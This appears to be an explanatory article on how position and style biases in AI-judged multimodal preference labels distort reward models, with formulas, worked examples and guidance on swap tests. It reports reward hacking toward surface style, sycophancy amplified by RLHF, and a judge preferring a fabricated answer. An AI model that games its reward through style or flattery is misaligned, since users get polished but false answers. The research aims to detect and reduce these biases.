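# Position bias and textual style bias in AI-labelled multimodal preference data, and how to remove them

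## What AI-generated preference labels are and where the two biases enter

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers train language models on them because people usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of the method, people make the comparisons. Since 2022, developers have also used AI models to make them. Researchers call an AI model that scores or compares answers a judge model, or judge. A multimodal judge sees both the image and the text in a prompt.

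An AI judge may systematically favour answers because of their place in the prompt (position bias) or because of their length, format, wording or tone (textual style bias). A model trained on the judge's labels can learn these biases too.

### From a photograph to a reward model

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a photograph shows a park bench and the question asks for the park's name. One model correctly answers that the photograph does not show the name. Another gives a name and says it is inscribed on the bench, which is false. Human annotators chose the first answer, but an AI judge given the same photograph, question and instructions chose the second.

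Zou and colleagues wanted to test judges, but a developer could also use such a verdict as training data. For example, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), a study of text-only tasks, Lee, Phatale and colleagues put two numbered answers into a prompt, ended it with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", and read off the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can serve as a graded label. More often, developers record only the winner, which gives a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the bench example, the invented name becomes the chosen answer and the honest reply becomes the rejected one, and the record doesn't show that people would have decided otherwise.

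A reward model learns from many such pairs to give a single number for how good an answer is. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, trained a multimodal one on 929,000 pairs. Builders usually start from a pretrained model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

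L = -E[log σ(r(x, y_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected))]

Here x is the prompt, including the image, and y_chosen and y_rejected are the two answers. The reward r(x, y) is the number the reward model gives answer y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ of the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's is the probability that the chosen answer wins the comparison. E is the average over all pairs in the dataset, log is the natural logarithm, and the minus sign makes the loss small when these probabilities are high.

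Suppose that, early in training, the reward model gives the honest answer about the bench a score of 1 and the invented name a score of -1. The label ranks the invented name higher, so the difference is -2, σ(-2) is about 0.12, and the loss on this pair is about 2.13. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the invented name relative to the honest answer. When the difference reaches +2, the loss has fallen to about 0.13. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The loss also doesn't depend on the reason for a label, so rewarding any feature that goes with winning can lower it, even if the feature has nothing to do with the image.

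Developers use a finished reward model in several ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the answering model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the answering model on preference pairs by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the reward model's scores determine which answer is which. Developers can also skip the reward model and run DPO on a judge's own labels, which *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes as common. The judge's biases then reach the answering model directly.

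### What counts as bias in a judge

A judge can be wrong without being biased. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate the two with a formula, which for two answers comes to this:

verdict = f(Q_1, Q_2, Z_1, Z_2, C)

Q_1 and Q_2 measure how well each answer does the task. Z_1 and Z_2 cover features of the answers that are irrelevant to the task, such as padding or a confident tone, and C is the context in which the judge sees the answers. An ideal verdict depends only on Q_1 and Q_2. A judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically change its verdict while Q_1 and Q_2 stay fixed. An error, by contrast, is a mistaken estimate of Q. For example, if a judge accepts an answer that gives 7 as the square root of 36 on the ground that 7 times 7 is 36, the judge may be bad at arithmetic rather than biased.

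When Zou and colleagues asked the judge model the question about the bench directly, it correctly answered that nobody could tell the name from the image. The model could therefore interpret the photograph correctly but did not use that ability when judging. They attribute the verdict to informativeness bias, a tendency to prefer the answer that says more, which remained strong even when they made the answers equally long. This bias is closely related to style bias, but it concerns how much an answer tells the reader and not only how it does so.

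A judge has position bias if, over many pairs, its verdicts tend to follow an answer's position rather than the answer itself. This can be tested by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. Their quality doesn't change, so an unbiased judge picks the same winner both times. A single reversal on a close pair is weak evidence of bias, since a judge with no preference for either position might also give inconsistent verdicts there. The favoured position differs between models. When verdicts stuck to one position after the order was swapped, the largest judge that Lee and colleagues tested mostly favoured the first answer, while the two smaller ones mostly favoured the second.

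Style bias is the same kind of fault, but it involves how an answer is written. A judge has style bias if its verdicts shift systematically when an answer is made longer without adding anything useful, given headings, or stated more confidently, since none of these changes improves the answer's quality. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with answers that are polished but false. In one example, the judge compares a plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with a claim that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater.

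### A judge's taste and a dataset's pattern

In papers, "style bias" can mean that a judge favours a certain style, or that style predicts the label in a dataset, whatever the cause. DT2IT-MRM mainly uses the second meaning.

Curci and colleagues give the dataset sense an exact form. Take a feature of style that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points, and let f equal 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it does not. Now guess the label of every pair from f alone, betting on the answer with bullet points and tossing a coin when both answers have them or neither does. The guess is right with probability

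Acc_f = P(f(y_chosen) > f(y_rejected)) + ½ P(f(y_chosen) = f(y_rejected))

The dataset is clean if Acc_f is ½ for every feature that should not matter. For example, bullet points can be common as long as they are equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

This condition fails easily. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer and a weaker model writes every rejected one. The first uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. Curci and colleagues prove that, if the two models write independently, Acc_f equals ½ plus half the gap between the two rates. In this example, Acc_f is 75%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower it. The calculation does not involve a judge, and every label in such a dataset could be correct.

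For the same reason, human labels do not rule the problem out. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had people rank answers from a fixed set of models, which for questions about images were Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-OV-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DT2IT-MRM objects that the chosen answers in this dataset often come from the stronger models, so a reward model may learn to recognise their style instead of good content. The paper raises this as a possibility based on how the dataset was built, and does not measure the link between style and label. The mathematics of Curci and colleagues suggests that the link depends on the models. When several models contribute and a fair judge decides each pair on quality, the link disappears if style and quality are unrelated across those models, but remains if, say, the better models also write longer answers.

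*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of reward models' quirks, found direct evidence of such patterns in text-only data. In 2,500 training examples with human labels, stylistic features appeared more often in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

A biased judge will also produce a biased dataset. If one model writes all the answers and the judge keeps picking the longest, length will predict the label. The two faults need different remedies, because making the judge fairer does not make a strong model's style harder to recognise, and changing which models write the answers does not stop a judge from favouring padded answers.

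### When a preference for style is legitimate

Textual style bias is the weight that a judge gives to style beyond what the style adds to the quality of the answer. A judge should give style some credit, because readers get more from a well-ordered answer than from a rambling one with the same facts, and a table may be the best reply to a question about a chart. One of the six criteria in DT2IT-MRM's judge instructions is language quality, meaning whether the answer is fluent, clear and to the point, in a tone that suits the task. Many judging prompts also ask for depth and detail. In the bench example, the confident reply deserves some credit for being specific, but not nearly enough to make up for a false name.

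In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose a workable standard for length bias. Length should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never puts a wrong answer above a right one. They tested this on school mathematics, where one can lengthen a solution without changing its result. Several recent reward models failed by penalising long correct solutions, so length bias can favour short answers as well as long ones.

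That standard works because correctness is most of what matters in a sum. A request to describe a picture has no such standard, and the obvious substitute is what people prefer. *WorldPM* (2025), a large-scale study of preference models, found that human preferences correlate with features of style, but that the models' predictions correlate with them more strongly. The excess can be read as bias, but that reading is only as good as the human baseline. According to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects people's votes on chatbot answers, longer, more confident or emoji-filled replies may win votes even when the information is no better, and this is hard to separate from what users genuinely want. So for open-ended questions there is no sharp line between taste and bias, and a claim to have removed style bias depends on how quality was defined.

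### Why developers use AI labels anyway

Researchers use AI-generated preference labels mostly because they are cheap. Lee and colleagues estimate that, for short text summaries at 2023 prices, an AI label costs about $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure includes asking the judge twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time. Human labelling of images is also slow. MM-RLHF took more than 50 annotators two months to produce about 120,000 pairs, and questions with long answers took over eight minutes each on average. The automatic part of DT2IT-MRM produced 337,000 single-image pairs.

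AI labels can also work about as well as human labels. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline 71% of the time and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for images. The MM-RLHF team decided against AI labels in early 2025 because even GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing answers. Figures in DT2IT-MRM suggest that later judges are only modestly better. On VL-RewardBench, which tests agreement with human preferences on image questions, GPT-4o scored 65.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 70.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. Lee and colleagues also warned that a judge's biases can pass into the labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them.

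### Where bias enters

Between the photograph and the finished pair there are four stages at which position or style can affect the label.

1. Generating the answers. If several models write them and one is usually better, its style will go with the chosen label however fair the judge is. DT2IT-MRM therefore takes the initial answers to any one prompt from a single model.

2. Prompting the judge. The prompt sets the criteria and supplies the evidence, and a judge that makes little use of the image has mainly the text to go on. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, replaced the image with a black rectangle, and several of the 26 judges they tested barely lowered their scores. DT2IT-MRM gives the judge a known good answer for comparison.

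3. Ordering the answers. Whenever a judge sees two or more answers together, one has to come first. With a random order, position bias mostly adds noise to the labels. With a fixed order, say the stronger model's answer always on top, it favours the same model every time and so turns into a link between style and label. DT2IT-MRM also scores each answer alone, where there is no order to favour.

4. Forming the pairs. Some developers skip the judge and always label the larger model's answer as chosen, which is the two-model case that Curci and colleagues analysed. Others manufacture one side of the pair. When all the answers to a question were equally good, the MM-RLHF annotators put deliberate errors into one to create a rejected answer, and when all were equally poor they wrote a correct one themselves. Either practice can leave a mark on one side of the pair, such as the traces of an edit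 or a human turn of phrase, that a reward model can detect without looking at the image.

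## How biased labels distort a reward model

Position bias and style bias distort a reward model differently because the model scores one answer at a time. Its input doesn't include the answer's position in the judge's prompt, so it can't learn to reward a position. If the order was randomized, position bias therefore acts mostly as noise in the labels. Style is part of the answer itself, so the model can learn to reward any style that tends to win, and it learns this false rule more precisely as the dataset grows.

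### Position bias when the order is random

Suppose a judge compares two answers, and the better one has a true quality advantage of d in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 - p)), the inverse of the logistic function σ, so a judge without position bias picks the better answer with probability σ(d). For d = 1 this is 0.73, so the judge still makes mistakes, but they don't depend on the order of the answers.

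Now let the judge add a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. The better answer wins with probability σ(d + b) if it comes first and σ(d - b) if it comes second. With a random order each case occurs half the time, so

P(correct label) = ½[σ(d + b) + σ(d - b)]

With d = 1 and b = 2, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. The bonus raises the chance of a correct label by 0.22 when it helps and lowers it by 0.46 when it hurts, because σ flattens as it nears 1.

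A reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss matches the difference between its two scores to the log-odds of the labels. Here the log-odds are log(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45, so the learned gap is less than half the true gap of 1. The gap keeps the right sign however large b becomes, because the better answer still wins more than half the time. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for a different source of wrong labels in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. If a share η of the labels is correct, the learned gap is log(η/(1 - η)), which is positive whenever η exceeds ½.

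In this sense position bias acts as noise. More labels give a more exact estimate of 0.45 and don't bring the gap back to 1, but a reward model needs only the sign of the gap to rank two answers correctly. The main drawback is that more data is needed. By the usual formula for the error of a proportion, establishing which answer is better takes about five times as many labels when 61% of them are correct as when 73% are.

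The bias shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. With b = 2, a true gap of 4 shrinks by about a third, to 2.7, while a gap of 0.5 shrinks by more than half, to 0.2. Treating b as a constant also overstates the judge's accuracy on close pairs, because position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A reward model trained on such labels may still separate good answers from bad ones, but it learns least about small differences.

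Some measured biases are much smaller than a bonus of 2. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the answer that people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second, so it favoured the second position. If every pair had the same quality gap, the bonus would be about 0.14, which would barely change the average accuracy. Real pairs vary, so the true bonus is probably somewhat larger.

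Other judges come closer to the worked example. Lee and colleagues found that their largest judge picked the same position after a swap in 18% of pairs, and their smallest in 56%. If the order is random, the label on any such pair is a coin toss. Replacing about half the labels with coin tosses would also produce the example's drop from 0.73 to 0.61.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested noise of about that size. A text-only reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It scored 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were. So a reward model can remain useful despite a strongly biased judge if the order of the responses is random. The comparison is rough because the experiment's noise affected easy and hard pairs alike, while position bias mainly affects hard ones.

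### When the order follows the source

Shuffling works only if the order of the answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them. If a developer always lists the stronger model's answer first, the bonus no longer averages out. With b = 2, the learned gaps between the stronger model's answer and the weaker model's are as follows:

| Whose answer is better | True gap | Learned gap, random order | Learned gap, stronger model always first |
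|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger model's | 1 | 0.45 | 3 |
| The weaker model's | -1 | -0.45 | 1 |

When the weaker model writes the better answer, the judge now picks the wrong one 73% of the time. The reward model can't attribute the extra 2 to position, but the stronger model's formatting and wording are usually recognisable, and giving them a bonus of 2 lowers the loss across the dataset. The dataset therefore has a style bias even though the judge has no style preference. If both answers come from the same model, there is no consistent style difference to reward, which is one reason for the same-model sampling described later.

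Fixed orders occur in practice. DT2IT-MRM reports that the original evaluation of R1-Reward, a reward model that writes a comparison of two answers, always put the chosen answer before the rejected one. This was a test set, not a training set, but a model that favoured the first position would have scored well on it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument in general form for human labellers whose judgement may shift under stress. They treat the labels as an average over hidden conditions. Effects that favour no particular kind of answer fade as labels accumulate, but a consistent shift remains however many labels are collected, even if the labellers work independently. Their paper offers a hypothesis about people and does not measure such a shift, but the same algebra applies to an AI judge whose hidden condition is the order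 of the answers. The claim about fading needs one correction, because a first-place bonus that falls on answers at random leaves their ranking intact but still shrinks the gap between their scores.

### Style bias becomes part of the reward

For style, let Δs be the difference in style between two answers, for example 1 if only answer A has bullet points, and let γ be the weight that the judge gives this difference beyond what it adds to quality. With d now standing for A's quality minus B's, the log-odds that the label favours A are

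d + γΔs

Shuffling the answers doesn't remove the style term, because the style moves with the answer. The reward model lowers its loss by learning a reward equal to quality plus γ times style. If A is slightly worse than B (d = -0.5) but has the bullet points, and γ = 1, the log-odds are 0.5 and the labeller prefers A 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will rank the worse answer higher.

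A reward model can also learn to score answers partly on style even when the judge ignores style, as in the two-model case from the previous section. If the reward model can't assess quality well, perhaps because it reads the image poorly, a style that the better answers tend to share helps it predict the label.

Training against the reward makes the favoured style more common. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, the ideal outcome multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A style bonus of γ therefore multiplies the odds of a styled answer against an equally good plain one by exp(γ/λ). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which the labels shift from 50% to 53%, adding only 0.12 to the learned gap. With λ = 0.1, that would multiply the odds by about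 3.3, so a style that began in half of the answers would end up in 77% of them.

Actual training does not reach this ideal, and the result depends on how else the answers differ. But style is easy to optimise for. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that optimisation drifts towards surface features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar formal account of agreement with the user. In its idealised model, whether agreement increases or decreases depends only on the bias of the labels on pairs where just one answer agrees with the user.

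The clearest experimental evidence comes from text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing lists or bold text from a dataset labelled by GPT-4, then trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting. It scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time, which is almost neutral. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, making up only 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of biased data on bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs were probably enough because the rest of the data contained no lists, and so gave the model no other information about their value.

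Zhang, Xiong and colleagues next used four of their reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. The starting model, Llama-3-8B, already used lists and bold text heavily, and all four trained versions used them more. The increase occurred even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data, so the added pairs don't account for all of it.

Human-labelled data show a weaker form of the same pattern. In the training examples that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* analysed, when only one of the two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of that preference may be deserved, so the study also rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Averaged over five features, the presence of the feature correlated at -0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model trained on data of this kind, so the model favoured features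 that people, on balance, slightly disliked.

### Text-only shortcuts in image data

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a related fault in multimodal reward models, using three public datasets. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each prompt. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers.

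The researchers trained one reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, an open model that reads images and text. They tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
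| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset each was trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other datasets. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID and slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A reward model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

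Accuracy could drop between datasets for reasons other than bias, since datasets differ in their questions and in what their makers counted as better. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore tested reward models without images. When they removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on the dataset used for training fell by just 1.2 points on average. Reward models trained and tested without images still ranked 85.4% of VLFeedback pairs, 99.5% of POVID pairs and 85.5% of RLHF-V pairs correctly. When the researchers trained with images and removed them only for the test, accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This is stronger evidence that the reward models relied mostly on text, because they could have learned to use the images during training.

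The researchers then measured how much this reliance on text lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data. For each reward model, they trained a text-only twin on the same pairs and sorted test pairs from another dataset by whether the twin ranked them correctly. They then compared the accuracy of the full reward model, with images, on the two groups. Its accuracy was 14.2 to 57.5 points lower on the pairs the twin got wrong, with an average difference of 39.5 points. The difference should be small if the full model judges mainly by the image. The researchers call it shortcut-failure degradation, and their reweighting remedy, described later, builds on the same idea.

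The 39.5-point gap probably overstates the harm from shortcuts. Some pairs are hard for any model, and some have wrong labels. Both tend to fall in the group the twin gets wrong, where they lower the full model's accuracy whether or not it ignores the image. Still, a gap this large makes it unlikely that the image decided most verdicts.

Text-only shortcuts also include more than style. Without the picture, a reward model can penalize an answer for ignoring the question, contradicting itself or describing something improbable, and these can be sound reasons. The experiments therefore measure reliance on text in general and give no separate figure for style. They also provide little evidence about AI judges in particular, because only VLFeedback has AI labels, and they don't test position bias.

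### What the shortcuts consist of

Answer length can't be the main shortcut within each dataset. When Li, Wen and colleagues removed pairs from the test sets until the chosen answer was longer exactly as often as it was shorter, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. But length may partly explain why training on POVID and testing on RLHF-V gave the worst results. The chosen answer was the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, compared with 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a reward model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would be wrong on most of RLHF-V.

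The researchers found a more specific pattern in POVID, where inserting false details into a good answer often adds description that the question didn't ask for. Because this extra description marks the rejected answer, the reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one pair, neither the full reward model nor its text-only counterpart ranked the correct answer higher. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the score of 99.5% without images. DT2IT-MRM also objects to error-injected data because reward models learn the pattern of the editing.

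Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that reward models rely on such patterns because they are easier to learn than the fine detail of an image. To test this, they divided each image into more parts so that the models could see it in finer detail. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose somewhat for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from 6 parts to 12 hardly reduced the shortcut-failure gap. Better access to the image does not seem to be enough to prevent shortcuts while the text alone predicts the labels.

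An experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the author's style. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a fixed model, Qwen3-VL-2B, using pairs of captions for the same image. In each pair, a person had written the chosen caption and Qwen3-VL-2B had written the rejected one. On Multimodal RewardBench, a test made of other models' answers, the resulting reward model picked the better answer 36% of the time, well below chance. It scored 68.9% when Qwen3-VL-2B had written both training captions and the rejected one was an altered copy of the chosen one.

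In an idealised version of reward model training, the optimal reward for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, up to a scale factor and a constant. The ratio is how common the answer is among the chosen answers divided by how common it is among the rejected ones. Any difference between the two groups affects this ratio, including author, length and tone, which explains why the reward model in the experiment learned to recognise human writing. This was useless on a benchmark where models had written both answers, and it harmed the reward model's choice of captions. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 machine-written captions, its choices mentioned objects not in the picture more often than random choices did in all four tests (42% against 39% on average).

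The training pairs don't fully determine which shortcut a reward model learns. In another set of pairs from the same study, the rejected captions were about 5% shorter than the chosen ones on average. In scoring layers trained on these pairs, the reward correlated with length at -0.57 on a small version of Qwen3-VL and +0.44 on a larger one. An imbalance in a dataset is a warning sign, but you can't predict from it how strongly, or even in which direction, a given reward model will respond.

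### When a biased reward model picks the answers

Li, Wen and colleagues also used their reward models to choose between answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. The reward model trained on VLFeedback improved the scores on all three benchmarks. The one trained on RLHF-V lowered the score on MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, from 43.4 without selection to 39.9. The one trained on POVID lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers about images, from 73.3 to 69.6. GPT-4o's grades may be biased too, so small differences mean little, but in these two cases a developer would have done better without the reward model.

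In both datasets behind these failures, one answer in each pair is an edited version of the other, while the answers in VLFeedback come straight from models. Three datasets are too few to separate this difference from the others. Still, the dataset with AI labels produced the reward model that transferred best, and the one with human corrections did worse, so the source of the labels mattered less here than one might expect.

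## Testing a judge for position bias

A swap test checks for position bias by running the judge on each pair of responses in both orders. It needs no human labels, but it measures only consistency, so a judge that preferred the response with the invented park name in both orders would pass.

### How to run a swap test

1. Choose the pairs. Draw a few hundred at random from the data the judge will label, because some kinds of pairs produce far more flips than others. Spread them over many prompts, since ten pairs about one photograph are less informative than ten pairs about ten photographs.

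2. Keep the prompt and settings that will produce the real labels. A change of layout can reverse the favoured position.

3. Randomise the starting order. Toss a coin to decide which answer comes first, then make a second, separate call with the order reversed. The first calls alone then show what a developer would get by asking once per pair. Record the winning answer and not just its letter, because a judge that replies "A" both times has picked two different answers.

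4. Decide whether to allow ties. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that forced choices can't reveal how often a labeller considers two answers equal. If the judge may declare a tie, the test needs a rule for it. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, count a tie as consistent only if it is still a tie after the swap. It helps to report switches between a tie and a winner separately from full reversals, which are the more serious fault.

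5. Count invalid replies separately. In Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, twelve judges gave a readable verdict in both orders in 84.5% of cases on average, and the worst of them in only 54.6%. Dropping the failures without saying so may leave an unusually easy sample, while calling them flips blames position for a formatting problem.

6. Repeat some calls without swapping anything. Many judges change their verdicts on identical prompts, and these repeats show how many flips to expect from chance alone.

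### Flip rate and directional bias

If the judge must name a winner, each pair has one of three outcomes. The same answer wins both times, the first slot wins both times, or the second slot wins both times. With N pairs in total, of which n_1 always go to the first slot and n_2 always go to the second,

flip rate = (n_1 + n_2) / N

directional bias = (n_1 - n_2) / N

Suppose a judge gives stable verdicts on 130 of 200 pairs, always picks the first slot on 50, and always picks the second on 20. Its flip rate is (50 + 20)/200, or 35%, and its directional bias is (50 − 20)/200, or +15 points.

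If a developer had asked about each pair only once, in random order, the preferred answer in the 130 stable pairs would have come first about half the time, giving the first slot about 65 wins. The 50 always-first pairs would add 50, and the 20 always-second pairs would add none. The first slot would then win about 115 times out of 200, or 57.5%. In general, its share of wins is 50% plus half the directional bias.

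The first slot's win rate is therefore a poor test on its own. If the 70 unstable pairs had split evenly between the slots, the directional bias would be zero and the first slot would win exactly half the time, but the order would still decide 35% of the labels.

The direction of the bias matters most when the order is fixed. If the stronger model's answer always came first in the original example, it would win 50 of the 70 unstable pairs instead of about 35.

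With a sample of 200 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 42% for the flip rate and from about +7 to +23 points for the directional bias. These estimates are precise enough to detect a large bias and its direction, but not to rank two judges whose flip rates differ by five points.

Flips can also occur without position bias. The unbiased judge in the previous section picked the better answer 73% of the time when the true gap was 1. If its two verdicts on a pair are independent, they will disagree in 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%, of such pairs. These flips divide about evenly between the slots, so the directional bias stays near zero. It could also be near zero for a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Calling the judge several times in each order can distinguish these cases, because a judge with this kind of bias keeps favouring the same slot on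 the same pair.

If the judge gives probabilities, swapping the answers measures the bias more finely. In the notation of the previous section, the log-odds that an answer wins are d + b when it comes first and d - b when it comes second. Half the difference is the position bonus b, and half the sum is the quality gap d. For the earlier probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, the log-odds are 3 and -1, so b = 2 and d = 1. A single order gives only the sum d + b, so it can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of position. *BayesJudge* proves this and gives a method for estimating the bonus from verdicts without probabilities on many swapped pairs.

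### Measurements on text

The most detailed recent test is in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Four models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges each compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The researchers kept nearly every summary within 10% of a target length so that length could not decide the result. They also tested two layouts, with the article before or after the summaries. The judges could not declare a tie in this part of the study.

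| Judge | Flip rate, article first | Directional bias, article first | Flip rate, article last | Directional bias, article last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | +51.3 | 32.7% | -18.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | -6.7 | 45.9% | -25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | +3.8 | 48.6% | -31.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | +13.3 | 23.7% | -1.0 |

With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b has almost no directional bias but flips many of its verdicts. Much of this seems to be random variation, since 14.9% of its verdicts changed when the researchers repeated identical prompts on a quarter of the articles. That could account for more than half of its flips. In the same test, only 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed, so nearly all of its 45.9% flip rate must come from the order.

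Mikhailov and colleagues tested a wider range of judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with ties allowed. On average, the judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of cases and the second in 4.2%, and the remaining 16% were apparently switches to or from a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts, while the small Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1% and picked the first slot both times in 45.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B picked the first slot both times about as often as the second (4.9% against 5.7%) but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts.

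*BayesJudge* reports the most one-sided result, using pairs of summaries from SummEval, an older dataset with human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. The estimated bonus for the second answer, converted to log-odds, is about 4.7, more than twice the bonus in the previous section's worked example. On the same task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 inconsistent pairs and an estimated bonus close to zero.

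The direction of a model's position bias can vary between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both studies of summaries but the first slot in PRIMEAPE, by 22.1% to 6.7%. A published figure for a judge therefore can't replace testing that judge on the task at hand.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

How close two answers are in quality has a large effect on whether a judge stays consistent when their order is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE, with 650 questions and six answers to each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders and could declare ties. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts were inconsistent.

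| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These rates combine position bias with random variation, and the paper does not report which position the judges favour. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions, and different people judged the two orders, so they also include ordinary disagreement between people. Even so, the rates are much higher in the second column than in the first for every judge. Taking all the answers to a prompt from one model, as DT2IT-MRM initially does, removes the style differences between models but leaves the judge with closer pairs, on which its verdicts are less stable. A swap test on answers from a mixture of models would therefore overstate the judge's stability on these pairs.

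Ai and colleagues tested still closer pairs, in which both answers were essentially the same text with an advertisement in a different place. They used eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the most stable of them changed about a quarter of their decisions when the order of the answers was swapped.

Similar wording predicts flips much less well than similar quality does. Zarei and colleagues measured how alike the two summaries in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that didn't. But all of their pairs were near-paraphrases, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the answers differ widely.

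Flip rates from tests with and without a tie option are not comparable, because offering a tie changes the results in ways that are hard to predict. In the same study, it reduced full reversals in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But in six of the eight it raised the total share of inconsistent pairs, because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were ties in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, apparently because the extra wording in the prompt changed its choices.

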